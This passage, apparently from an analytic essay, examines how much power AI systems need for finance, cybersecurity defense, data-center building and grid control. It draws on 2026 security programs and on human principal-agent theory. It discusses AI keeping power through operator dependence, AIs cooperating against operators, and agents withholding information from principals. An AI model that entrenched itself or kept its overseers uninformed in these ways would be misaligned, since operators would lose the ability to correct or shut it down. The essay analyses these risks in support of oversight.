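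Turner's formula gives a different answer again. Money that the owner adds on a fixed schedule does not count against the AI, and neither does a purchasing account that the firm would open whatever the AI did. But if the firm grows because the AI trades well, each good decision can count as a gain. The measure also includes what the AI could obtain later. Suppose the AI is sure to reach $1 million in 21 years and keep its job, its goals give no reward until then, and each year of delay reduces the reward by 5%. Its position on the first day is already worth about 34% of its position after 21 years, so the measure rises only about threefold while the money grows a hundredfold.

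A larger firm's manager may also be harder to replace. If changing managers costs 5% of the firm's money, it costs $500 at the start and $50,000 at the end. So even an owner who can dismiss the AI at any time has a reason to tolerate more misconduct from it as the firm grows.

The billion-dollar company on Ngo's ladder is 10,000 times larger than Luna's starting budget. The argument about that company assumed an AI able to outwit established competitors, and no AI in these trials has done so outside a simulation. The trials show that an AI can manage a budget, choose staff and order stock while someone else owns the business, but not that it can win a market that way. An owner trying to win one may be tempted to raise the AI's spending limit and require approval for fewer decisions.

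## Securing computer systems

Letting an AI act without approval may make a shop owner somewhat faster than a competitor, but it may help a security team much more, because an intruder can finish copying a customer database before anyone has read a request for permission. Critics also cite security as a standard example of work that an AI can't do without power. How well the example supports their argument depends on what access the work needs and who ends up holding that access.

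### What defenders need

An AI defending software has to see the code, and one defending a company's network has to see the list of machines, the login records, and sometimes the passwords. Anyone can read open-source code, so reading it gives an AI no special access, but the records of a live network give it much more. The owner can close the AI's account at any time but can't retrieve copies of data that the AI has already sent elsewhere.

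The AI also learns about flaws that an attacker could use, and this knowledge is the hardest thing to withdraw. Someone with a list of unrepaired flaws in popular software has a way into many systems until their owners install repairs. If the operator, the company that runs the AI, erases the AI's working files after each run, the AI keeps nothing, although a later run might find the same flaws again. The operator still has the list, so it gains most of this power.

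Some jobs also require the right to change systems while they are running, for example to disconnect an infected laptop. The owner delegates this authority and can end it by cancelling the AI's credentials. Any changes the AI made will remain, so the owner also has to look for accounts or programs it left behind.

Turner's penalty would barely apply when the AI discovers a flaw it could just as easily have found a step later. But repairing the flaw lowers the AI's power, because the AI can no longer exploit it, and Turner's original formula would penalize that loss. A penalty on gains alone suits defensive work better.

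### Who received access in 2026

On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. SecurityWeek reported that about 50 organizations had access in the early months because Anthropic feared that wider access would lead to abuse.

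In August Anthropic let more customers benefit from a later model, Mythos 5, without giving them direct access to it. According to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), a business chooses the code to scan and gets back a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair. The business can't ask the model to write an attack, and a person has to approve every repair.

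OpenAI's Daybreak program lets approved defenders use its models directly. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards removed, for tasks like reviewing code and investigating intrusions. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained for security research. The company checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires them to attest that their work is authorized.

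The tiers make a large difference. On OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had complained of high refusal rates before the change.

OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers would get its advanced security functions, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI also runs software that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorized. The company warned that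 this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface stops.

Most of these limits govern people. Identity checks and tiers keep powerful models away from criminals, but don't reduce what an approved customer's AI can do once it is running. The monitoring does, as does training models to stay in scope, which OpenAI emphasizes for its November model, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. In one test, it stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, against 94.49% for its predecessor, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*

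The companies can also withdraw access, which gives them some power over the defenders who rely on it. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* quotes Max Justicz, a Blue user who found a severe flaw affecting a widely used version of Linux in about two hours. Justicz thinks OpenAI has since weakened Blue's ability to find flaws. He also said he joined by uploading a photo of his driver's license, so a tighter limit may be reasonable.

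### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The largest programs look for flaws in open-source software, where the people who maintain each project decide what to change. In Anthropic's program, Claude identifies possible flaws, and six outside security firms try to reproduce them and report the real ones to maintainers. Anthropic also sends some directly to maintainers without this check. It tells maintainers privately and gives them time to fix the flaws before it publishes the details.

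Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, also writes repairs for maintainers to consider. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) gives the program's figures for 68 projects. OpenAI also spent about $1.21 million auditing the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

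| Program | Candidates from the AI | Next stage | Repairs accepted or released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scans, November 2, 2026 | 37,966 | Outside firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed | 629 |
| Patch the Planet, October 25, 2026 | 1,995 | 679 repairs written | 466 |
| OpenAI's Linux kernel audit, November 2026 | More than 2,300 | Agents reproduced 1,724 | 61, with 43 more in preparation |

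The kernel audit is the clearest example of flaws taking longer to fix than to find. Agents listed the candidates within 12 hours and finished testing them after 30. They found 948 distinct flaws that would let an ordinary user take control of a machine. By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, the maintainers had fixed 61 of these, about 6%.

Anthropic likewise says that human review limits the pace. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had repaired about 12% of them. Roughly 28,000 candidate flaws had not reached an outside firm or a maintainer. Even if many are duplicates or false alarms, Anthropic has to guard a large private list of ways into other people's software.

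Critics dispute how good the findings are. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% confirmed includes real flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers may never fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 1,670 flaws marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger and only 217 marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier had objected, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to understand why.

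OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes better results from a European review of 27 software projects that used several companies' models. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed. The variation suggests that results depend heavily on how carefully people check findings before passing them on. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces a free scanner that maintainers can choose to join, intended to address the shortage of reviewers. VulnCheck complains that this moves the checking to the maintainers.

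### Advice, proposals and acting alone

An AI that only advises needs very little authority. Poland's national cybersecurity team, for example, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. Its researchers directed the work, tested the flaws on real devices and reported them to the manufacturer, which released fixes. This arrangement is the slowest because people must do everything after the discovery.

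If the AI also writes the repair, people have less to do. In Daybreak's Defense Factory, agents trace a flaw through the code and prepare a repair, and engineers review and test it before adding it to the program (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*, 2026).

The AI can also check the results. Claude found that strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, even when administrators had excluded the feature. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026), Anthropic supplied fixes and the maintainers released a new version. Claude then found two gaps in that version, which Anthropic and the maintainers closed in the next release. The changes together cut the code that strangers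 could reach by about a fifth in a standard installation, and Claude never needed access to anyone's running server.

Proposals still have to wait for a reviewer, and then for users to install the new version. The wait has some value. Trail of Bits found 21 regressions, meaning things that a repair broke, in more than 130 changes that projects had accepted after human review. Sixteen affected how the software worked, one slowed it down and four broke building or testing. The company says none weakened a security protection. Human review therefore doesn't guarantee a good repair, but an AI that installed its own repairs would have one fewer check.

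An AI that acts without waiting for human approval might install a repair as soon as it has written one, or cut off a suspicious connection within a second, but its mistakes take effect just as fast. A compromise is to have software check the AI's requests. OpenAI urges Daybreak customers who use Codex to switch from full access to a mode called auto-review, which evaluates actions that need extra permissions and can block risky ones. This takes far less time than asking a person. But if the reviewer is a model similar to the one it checks, it may make the same mistakes, as Claudius and its AI boss did with the onion contract.

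### The argument from speed

OpenAI expects attackers to use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, including without any human guidance, and says that defenders have a narrowing window to prepare. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) set a goal of patching software "at machine speed". The critics can argue from this that a useful defender must be able to act alone, because one that waits for approval will lose if the attack is over before a person can approve the response.

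Much of defense doesn't have this deadline. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes OpenAI as saying that automatic patch generation is now "essential", but an AI can write patches automatically while people decide whether to use them. Leaving flaws open for weeks is dangerous, but so far attackers seem to have used few of those that Claude found. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 it had tracked, though that could change, and some attacks go unnoticed. The backlog may also be shrinking. In November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true".

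The argument is much stronger for attacks in progress. Suppose a security system raises an alert, and let p be the probability that the attack is real. If it is, acting at once instead of waiting for approval saves an amount L. If it isn't, the needless action costs C. Acting alone is better on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

As an invented example, suppose that waiting for human approval during a real attack would lose $1 million. Disconnecting one laptop by mistake might cost $200, so the AI should do it without asking whenever the probability of a real attack is above about 0.02%. Shutting down a hospital's whole network by mistake might cost $500,000, so the probability would have to be above a third. If an alert has a 5% chance of being real, the AI should therefore disconnect the laptop at once and wake someone up to approve shutting down the network.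 The loss from waiting depends on the attack. If the intruder needs a week to do damage and approval takes half an hour, that loss is close to zero and the AI might as well ask.

So speed can justify letting an AI act alone, but the case is strongest for small actions that people can easily undo. A company can authorize these in advance, much as the scientist in the laboratory example approved a list of compounds. It might let the AI disconnect up to ten machines for an hour each and require a person to approve any extension. The AI would then have limited authority over running systems, and the disconnections would end automatically. The rules should also keep the AI from changing administrators' accounts, its own activity records, or the controls that shut it off.

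Despite its argument about speed, OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in controlled environments, without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. An AI can find flaws and test repairs under these limits, but it would need access to a network to stop an intruder there.

A company may find it harder to withdraw an AI defender's authority than to grant it. If attacks outpace people, switching off the AI leaves the company unprotected until it finds a replacement, so it may keep a system it no longer trusts. The AI then retains power because the company depends on it, even if the AI did nothing to create that dependence. Simple fixed rules, or a second system from another supplier, would give the company a fallback. The company could also switch the AI off for an hour on a quiet day to test whether staff can manage without it.

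## Building infrastructure

Infrastructure looks like the work that most obviously requires an AI to have power, because building a power station or a factory takes land, money, materials and permission from public bodies, whereas a security team can test an AI's software repairs on a copy. Data centers are a useful test case because companies are building many of them and because their computing capacity would help an AI with almost any goal.

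In November 2026 the largest operating AI data center was probably the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its computing hardware can draw up to about 1,037 megawatts (MW), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2, ranked second at 946 MW, may be larger.

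A data center with 100 MW of computing hardware is about a tenth of that size. Cooling and other equipment would raise its peak demand to 120–140 MW on Epoch AI's usual assumptions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of the largest sites at tens of billions of dollars, so this one would probably cost a few billion. Based on their guidance to investors, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026), most of it for AI.

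### Seven powers and who holds them

Building the 100 MW site takes at least seven kinds of power, which different people and institutions hold.

| Power | Who holds it today | Could an AI do the work without it? | What would have to change for the AI to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | The company's board, lenders and bond buyers | Yes. It could forecast costs and compare loans | The company lets it borrow or move money without approval |
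| Land | The owner or landlord | Yes. It could compare sites and draft offers | The company lets it buy, lease and sell sites by itself |
| Grid connection | The grid operator and public regulators | Yes. It could study the effect on the grid and write the application | Regulators let software approve connections |
| Permits | State and local agencies | Yes. It could estimate emissions and prepare the forms | Agencies let software grant permits |
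| Contracts | Company officers | Yes. It could compare bids and check invoices | Officers give it the right to sign |
| Hiring | The company and its contractors | Yes. It could plan shifts and screen applicants | Employers let it hire and dismiss people without review |
| Control of plant and machines | Site staff and conventional automatic controls | Partly. It could recommend settings, but people can't approve every adjustment | Operators connect it to the controls and let it act alone |

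In most rows, the AI would gain real authority while someone else kept the formal right to decide. An AI can't own land, for instance, but it could control land through a company whose officers sign whatever it recommends.

Even the richest builders rely on others for some of these powers. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. The five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*), and investors can refuse to buy more.

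Contracts need more care because they can outlast the authority to sign them. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the same five companies have promised more than $3 trillion of future spending, including about $1.3 trillion in leases. Some of Meta's leases require payments for up to 30 years. Suppose an AI may commit its company to no more than $20 million a year, and it signs a 30-year lease at $10 million a year. Even if the company revokes the AI's authority the next day, it may still owe $300 million. A limit on an AI's signing authority should therefore apply to the total owed over a contract's full term.

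The finished machines are also a source of power. If the owner decides which programs run on them, an AI that only designed the building gains no power from them. But an AI that expects to run there might get more computing capacity by designing a better building, and Turner's penalty could then count good engineering as a gain in power. The owner can avoid this by fixing the AI's share of the machines before the design work starts, so that a better design doesn't increase its share.

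### The Texas pause

In 2026, Texas showed how much power public bodies hold over such projects. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid. By August, large users had asked it for 474,000 MW of new connections, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission to audit every data center seeking a connection. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists what each project had to disclose, including its public subsidies, its power and water use, and who controls it. Projects that failed to comply would not get a connection.

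That same day, ERCOT stopped approving connections for data centers of 75 MW or more, so a 100 MW project would have had to wait, however good its design or finances. As of November 28, nearly four months later, there was no public sign that the pause had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

The regulators got far more cooperation once they withheld something the companies needed. The commission had earlier asked 377 data center companies about their water and power use, and only 28 answered (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). During the pause, ERCOT received answers from 93% of 465 projects.

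In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. Campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* describes how the agency suspended those permits, shut down its entire automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to review. It could do this because its staff still knew how to process applications without the system. The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16.

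The pause didn't cover sites outside ERCOT's territory or projects that supply their own electricity. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, mentions a plant that Chevron is building to power a Microsoft data center without the grid. A builder who does this avoids the grid operator, but the plant still needs an air pollution permit if it burns gas. The rules may also change, since Abbott lost re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data center approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws.

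An AI told to get the site connected as soon as possible might do better if it could influence regulators or voters, as companies do when they lobby. This is the critics' weaker claim, that the best plan involves gaining power. But the AI doesn't need influence to build the data center, though without it the project has to wait for the public's decision, and the public may refuse.

### What AI does on the grid

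AI already helps plan where data centers connect to the grid. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government lab, is developing GridSearch, which screens thousands of possible connection points for places where a large new user would cause little cost or disruption. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* quotes Hendrik Hamann, the lab's chief AI scientist for this work, as saying that studies that used to take months or years now take minutes. ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for the same kind of planning, according to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026).

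Tools like these need no control over the grid. Engineers can use GridSearch to choose a few promising sites, then check them with slower physical simulations before anyone approves a connection. This checking becomes harder to keep up as applications increase. Hamann says that uncertainty about demand, generation and weather can produce billions of plausible scenarios, and that operators today analyze only a handful (POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). If a regulator relies on the AI to analyze the rest, the regulator still signs each approval, but the AI's model largely determines which projects are approved.

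AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, is helping to develop GridSearch while Amazon applies for its own connections. This is a conflict of interest, but it concerns Amazon's power rather than the AI's.

In control rooms, AI mostly advises operators. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is testing AI tools in a simulated control room, some of them with AWS. The tools could suggest where to send electricity, which parts of the grid to isolate and what kind of generation to use. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* quotes PNNL researcher Todd Hay, who wants to "augment human oversight" without giving operators more information than they can use.

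Some AI systems act on their own. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* says that grid operators have started to use AI to monitor power lines and isolate faults, and that such systems are making the grid work much faster than human operators can respond. Others automatically adjust the heating and cooling of commercial buildings, or delay electricity use until a cheaper time of day.

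RAND, a research organization, modeled how the last two would have performed in Europe during a very cold week. Adjusting heating and cooling more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Shifting when electricity is used also improved reserves but barely affected prices. A third system, which controlled wind turbines, saved almost nothing. None of these systems needs broad authority. A building's controller can change the temperature within limits set by the owner, but can't sign a contract or open another building's valves.

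### When switching off the AI stops the service

The critics' strongest argument concerns the last row of the table. A company can wait a week to sign a contract, but electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. If an AI does the matching and nothing else can, the operator still has the right to switch it off but can't do so without causing a blackout.

The 100 MW data center has the same problem with heat, since its computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Suppose an AI runs the cooling system, and the site keeps 1,000 cubic meters of chilled water in reserve. If the pumps keep running and the water can warm by 10°C before the computers have to shut down, the reserve can absorb the heat for about seven minutes. Staff who switch off the AI have that long to get another controller working. An hour's reserve would take about 8,600 cubic meters.

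Seven minutes is plenty if a conventional controller is waiting to take over, so a careful operator wouldn't depend on the AI at first. Critics argue that dependence can develop later because the AI works well. Suppose a region's power stations can supply 106 units of electricity and its peak demand is 100, leaving a reserve of 6. An AI that manages heating and cooling cuts peak demand to 94, doubling the reserve to 12. If the region keeps all its power stations, it can switch off the AI and return to a reserve of 6. But planners may decide that 6 was enough and close 6 units of generation to save money. The reserve is then 6 with the AI and zero without it.

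As with a company's AI defender, the dependence comes from the AI doing its job. A power penalty based on Turner's one-step comparison might miss this effect entirely, because one more day of good service hardly changes what planners will decide years later. A penalty that did count the effect would penalize the AI for being reliable.

An operator can become more dependent on AI when its neighbors use it too. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that the grid's overall performance began to decline as more of its operators used AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected ones. An operator that switched off its AI while its neighbors kept theirs would presumably have the same difficulty.

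There may also be few staff left. Oracle's representatives have said that the data center campus in Abilene, Texas, with about 824 MW of computing hardware, will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, but Kern cites a Texas Tribune estimate that running it takes about 100 people. A smaller site would need fewer. If an AI ran the plant for ten years, few of the remaining staff would have practice running it by hand. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's audit of its utilities' use of AI identified a risk in their "growing dependency".

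Factories have a slower version of the problem. Making a computer chip takes roughly three months, and the settings for each step can depend on how the earlier steps turned out. Suppose a factory starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day, and an AI chooses the settings for each one using records that only it can interpret. The factory would have about 90,000 unfinished wafers at any time. If it has spent an average of $2,000 on each, switching off the AI could destroy $180 million of goods.

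The owner could avoid most of this loss by letting the AI finish the wafers it had started while another system handled new ones. After three months the owner would no longer need the AI. This plan works well if the owner is switching to a cheaper system, but badly if the owner has stopped trusting the AI, because the AI would still run most of the factory for weeks after the decision to remove it.

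### Keeping an alternative

These examples show that a grid or a factory needs continuous control, but not that one AI has to provide it. An operator can have the AI recommend settings and a conventional controller apply them, within fixed limits on how far and how fast they may change. If the operator disconnects the AI, the plant keeps running at its last safe settings, probably less efficiently. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy takes a similar view, that AI in power plants depends on trusted control. Siemens Energy sells control systems to power plants and profits if customers agree with him, but the advice is sensible.

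Avoiding dependence on the AI costs money. In the power station example, the region would have to maintain 6 units of generation that it rarely needed. The factory would have to record its settings in a form that engineers or another system could use, and perhaps make a few wafers without the AI every week to check that it still could. A company that saved this money could undercut one that didn't, so competition would push both toward dependence.

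Regulators could require every plant to be able to run without its AI. A Texas law signed in 2025 sets a comparable condition for large new electricity users, who must accept that the grid operator may cut them off in an emergency. A regulator could similarly refuse to connect a plant until its owner had run it for a day with the AI switched off, and could require the same test every year. This rule would be easiest to impose before the plant opened, because once a city relied on the plant, refusing permission would mean cutting off the city's supply.

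Some future systems may have no conventional backup. If a grid became so complicated that only an AI could balance it, no standby controller or trained crew could take over, and the only substitute would be a second AI from another supplier. The operator could then stop using either AI, provided the two didn't cooperate against the operator, but couldn't do without AI altogether. Today's grids are far from this point, and use AI mainly for planning, advising operators and narrow automatic control.

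## Authority without ownership in human organisations

An owner who can't run a plant without its AI has the same problem that ministers have with the officials who know the files, and shareholders with the managers who know the business. For generations, officials and managers have directed enormous resources that belong to other people. Their record is evidence about whether an agent can do ambitious work while its principals keep the power.

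### Officials who own nothing they administer

The German sociologist Max Weber thought this separation was a basic feature of modern administration. *Bureaucracy* describes how a civil service keeps the office apart from the official's home, and public money and equipment apart from the official's own property. Weber saw the same principle in private business, where it applied even to the head of the firm. A tax collector may handle millions a year, but the money goes into the state's account and the ledgers stay in the building when he leaves.

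Weber noted that this arrangement developed slowly everywhere. Under the older practice of tax farming, a collector paid the ruler a fixed sum and kept whatever else he could extract, so every improvement in his methods made him richer. Modern officials need another source of income, so the arrangement requires the state to employ them and pay them a pension, according to the encyclopedia article *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021).

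Officials also acquire protection against their superiors. In the extract *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* (1922), Weber describes how bureaucracies try to secure officials' posts and promotions, and how regular disciplinary procedures replace superiors' arbitrary power. He thought the public tended to support this because it wanted less domination. But a procedure that stops a minister from dismissing an honest official on a whim also slows the dismissal of an obstructive one. Officials therefore keep some power that the minister can't withdraw at will.

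Beetham (1997), in *Bureaucracy*, quotes Weber's warning that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance". Weber gave this warning because he thought only a bureaucracy could handle the complicated administration of a mass industrial society. In his account, officials became powerful because nobody else could do their work, even though they owned none of the means of doing it.

### Managers and shareholders

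In business, the classic study is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. Some of its evidence came from an earlier article by Means, *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). Means distinguished having an interest in a business from having power over it. For example, a child who inherits a company owns it, but the child's guardian controls it. In a corporation, he held that control lies with whoever can actually choose the board of directors.

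At the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1929, the managers could practically choose their own successors, though they owned very little of the company. The largest shareholder had 0.34% of the stock, and the twenty largest together had 2.7%. No director or officer was among the twenty, and none held as much as 0.1%. A shareholder with so few votes could ignore the annual election or sign a form giving the votes to a committee. The existing management appointed the committee, which voted for the directors. The nearest parallel Gardiner Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope chooses the cardinals and the cardinals choose the next Pope.

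Means then classified the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies, which held nearly half of the country's corporate wealth outside finance. Managers controlled 44% of these companies, with 58% of the group's wealth. People who owned at least half of the stock controlled only 11% of the companies, with 6% of the wealth. Others controlled companies through legal devices. For example, the Van Sweringen brothers used a chain of holding companies, each controlling the next, to control eight railroads with assets of over $2 billion by investing less than $20 million.

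The figures are rough because Means had reasonably definite information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and relied on newspapers and Wall Street gossip for many of the rest. Later historians have also disputed how complete the separation was. Cheffins and Bank (2009) review these challenges in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* and conclude that American companies never had a wholesale separation of ownership from control, but that Berle and Means remain a valid starting point.

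Means found the widest separation of ownership from control in railroads and utilities, the great infrastructure projects of their day. Building and running them required managers to have a great deal of authority, but not to own them. However, that authority was hard to revoke in practice, because shareholders had the formal right to replace the managers but were rarely able to use it.

### What delegation costs

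Adam Smith expected trouble from such arrangements. In 1776 he wrote that company directors, who manage other people's money, could not be expected to watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own. Two centuries later, Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, turned this worry into an account of costs. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. If both pursue their own interests, the agent won't always do what is best for the principal. They call the resulting expense the agency cost and divide it into:

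- monitoring costs, which the principal pays to watch and limit the agent, including through budgets, pay schemes and operating rules
- bonding costs, which the agent pays to guarantee good behavior or to compensate the principal for bad behavior
- the residual loss, which is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve her best

Suppose a manager's extravagance and poor decisions would cost a shop's owner $50,000 a year if nobody checked. An audit costs $10,000 and cuts the loss to $25,000. A second audit would cost another $10,000 but save only $5,000 more, so the owner knowingly accepts the $25,000 loss. If the manager also pays $2,000 for insurance that would repay the owner after a theft, the agency cost is $37,000, the sum of the audit, the insurance and the remaining loss.

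Ownership affects how much an agent cares about waste. A sole owner who spends an unnecessary dollar on office furniture loses the whole dollar. The directors of the Pennsylvania Railroad together owned at most 0.7% of its stock, so an unnecessary dollar cost them less than one cent in total. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) identifies Jensen's central idea as the claim that people in organizations have different interests and that organizations must manage the resulting conflicts to keep costs down. Giving managers shares is one way to do this, but it works by making them partial owners.

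The same problem recurs at lower levels of an organization, because a manager needs the cooperation of others, such as divisional vice presidents, and can't control them perfectly either. Jensen and Meckling conclude that these people will also divert some resources to their own ends, so every level has agency costs.

### What the law lets a principal take back

Agency law covers many of the details of delegation between people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to do it. Actual authority includes implied authority to take steps that are necessary or incidental to the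 task. For example, a manager told to keep a shop open may replace a broken lock without asking, but he may not sell the building.

The principal can revoke actual authority at any time, even if she promised not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Apparent authority can last longer. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act for her. Suppose an owner dismisses her shop manager on Monday, and on Tuesday he orders $30,000 of goods from a supplier who has dealt with him for years. The supplier has no reason to know about the dismissal, so the owner may have to pay. To withdraw the manager's power completely, she has to tell both him and the people he deals with. Similarly, *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) explains that a contract limiting an agent's authority doesn't bind outsiders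 who are unaware of the limit.

Some powers can't normally be revoked. A borrower who pledges shares to a lender may give the lender the power to sell them if the loan goes unpaid, and can't cancel that power the day before the payment is due. The Restatement distinguishes this power from an agent's authority because the lender holds it for the lender's own benefit. An ordinary agent holds authority for the principal's benefit, so the principal can revoke it.

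An agent also has a duty of loyalty. He may not take secret payments from suppliers, compete with the principal while working for her, or use her property or confidential information for his own purposes. She can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only if he tells her the relevant facts and deals with her fairly, and her consent must cover a specific act or type of act rather than his conduct in general.

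In law, an agent must be under the principal's control as well as loyal, so someone who acts for another person's benefit but takes no instructions from them is not their agent. DeMott describes a 2013 US Supreme Court case about campaigners who had sponsored a California ballot measure against same-sex marriage. When the state's officials declined to defend the measure, the campaigners tried to defend it in court, claiming to act as the state's agents. The court disagreed, partly because the campaigners "answer to no one".

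The law doesn't make an agent give up everything he gained. A manager who leaves can use the skills he acquired in the job and open a competing shop, and he may prepare for this before he leaves if he does nothing otherwise wrongful. People who delegate work have long tolerated agents keeping some power of this kind.

### A model of formal and real authority

A principal can have the full legal right to decide and still have little influence on what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain this with a model in which a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look identical at first. Each spends effort to find out what the projects would yield. The principal learns everything with probability E and the agent with probability e, and otherwise each learns nothing.

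The principal has formal authority, so she can overrule the agent. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, she approves whatever he proposes, because his favorite is probably acceptable to her. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. If neither is informed, they do nothing, because at least one project would be very bad for her and choosing at random would risk picking it.

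Suppose the principal is informed with probability 0.2 and the agent with probability 0.9. The table shows the result in each case and compares it with the result if the principal gave the agent the formal right to decide.

| Who is informed | Probability | Whose choice prevails if the principal has the right to decide | Whose choice prevails if the agent has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | Agent's | Agent's |
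| Both | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | Principal's | Agent's |
| Only the principal | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | Principal's | Principal's |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | No project | No project |

The agent's choice prevails 72% of the time, although he has no formal right to decide. That right changes the result only when both parties are informed, which happens 18% of the time.

How much this harms the principal depends on how similar her interests are to the agent's. Suppose her favorite project earns her $100, and the agent's favorite is the same project half the time and earns her nothing otherwise. On average she gets 0.2 × $100 from the projects she picks and 0.72 × $50 from the ones he picks, or $56 in total. She would get $47 if she gave him the right to decide, and $100 if she had perfect information.

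She could study the projects more closely, but the agent would then gain less from investigating them, because she would be more likely to overrule him. Suppose she raises her chance of being informed from 0.2 to 0.5, and his falls from 0.9 to about 0.56, in proportion to how often she leaves the choice to him. His choice now prevails 28% of the time. Her average profit rises to about $64, before subtracting the cost of her extra work, but 22% of the time nobody finds a project.

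The agent may also keep the principal uninformed on purpose. If she is informed, he gets his favorite project only when she likes it too, which is half the time, whereas if she is uninformed, he gets it whenever he is informed, which is 90% of the time. So he does better by withholding anything that would make the projects easier for her to study. If their interests matched perfectly, he would want her to know as much as possible.

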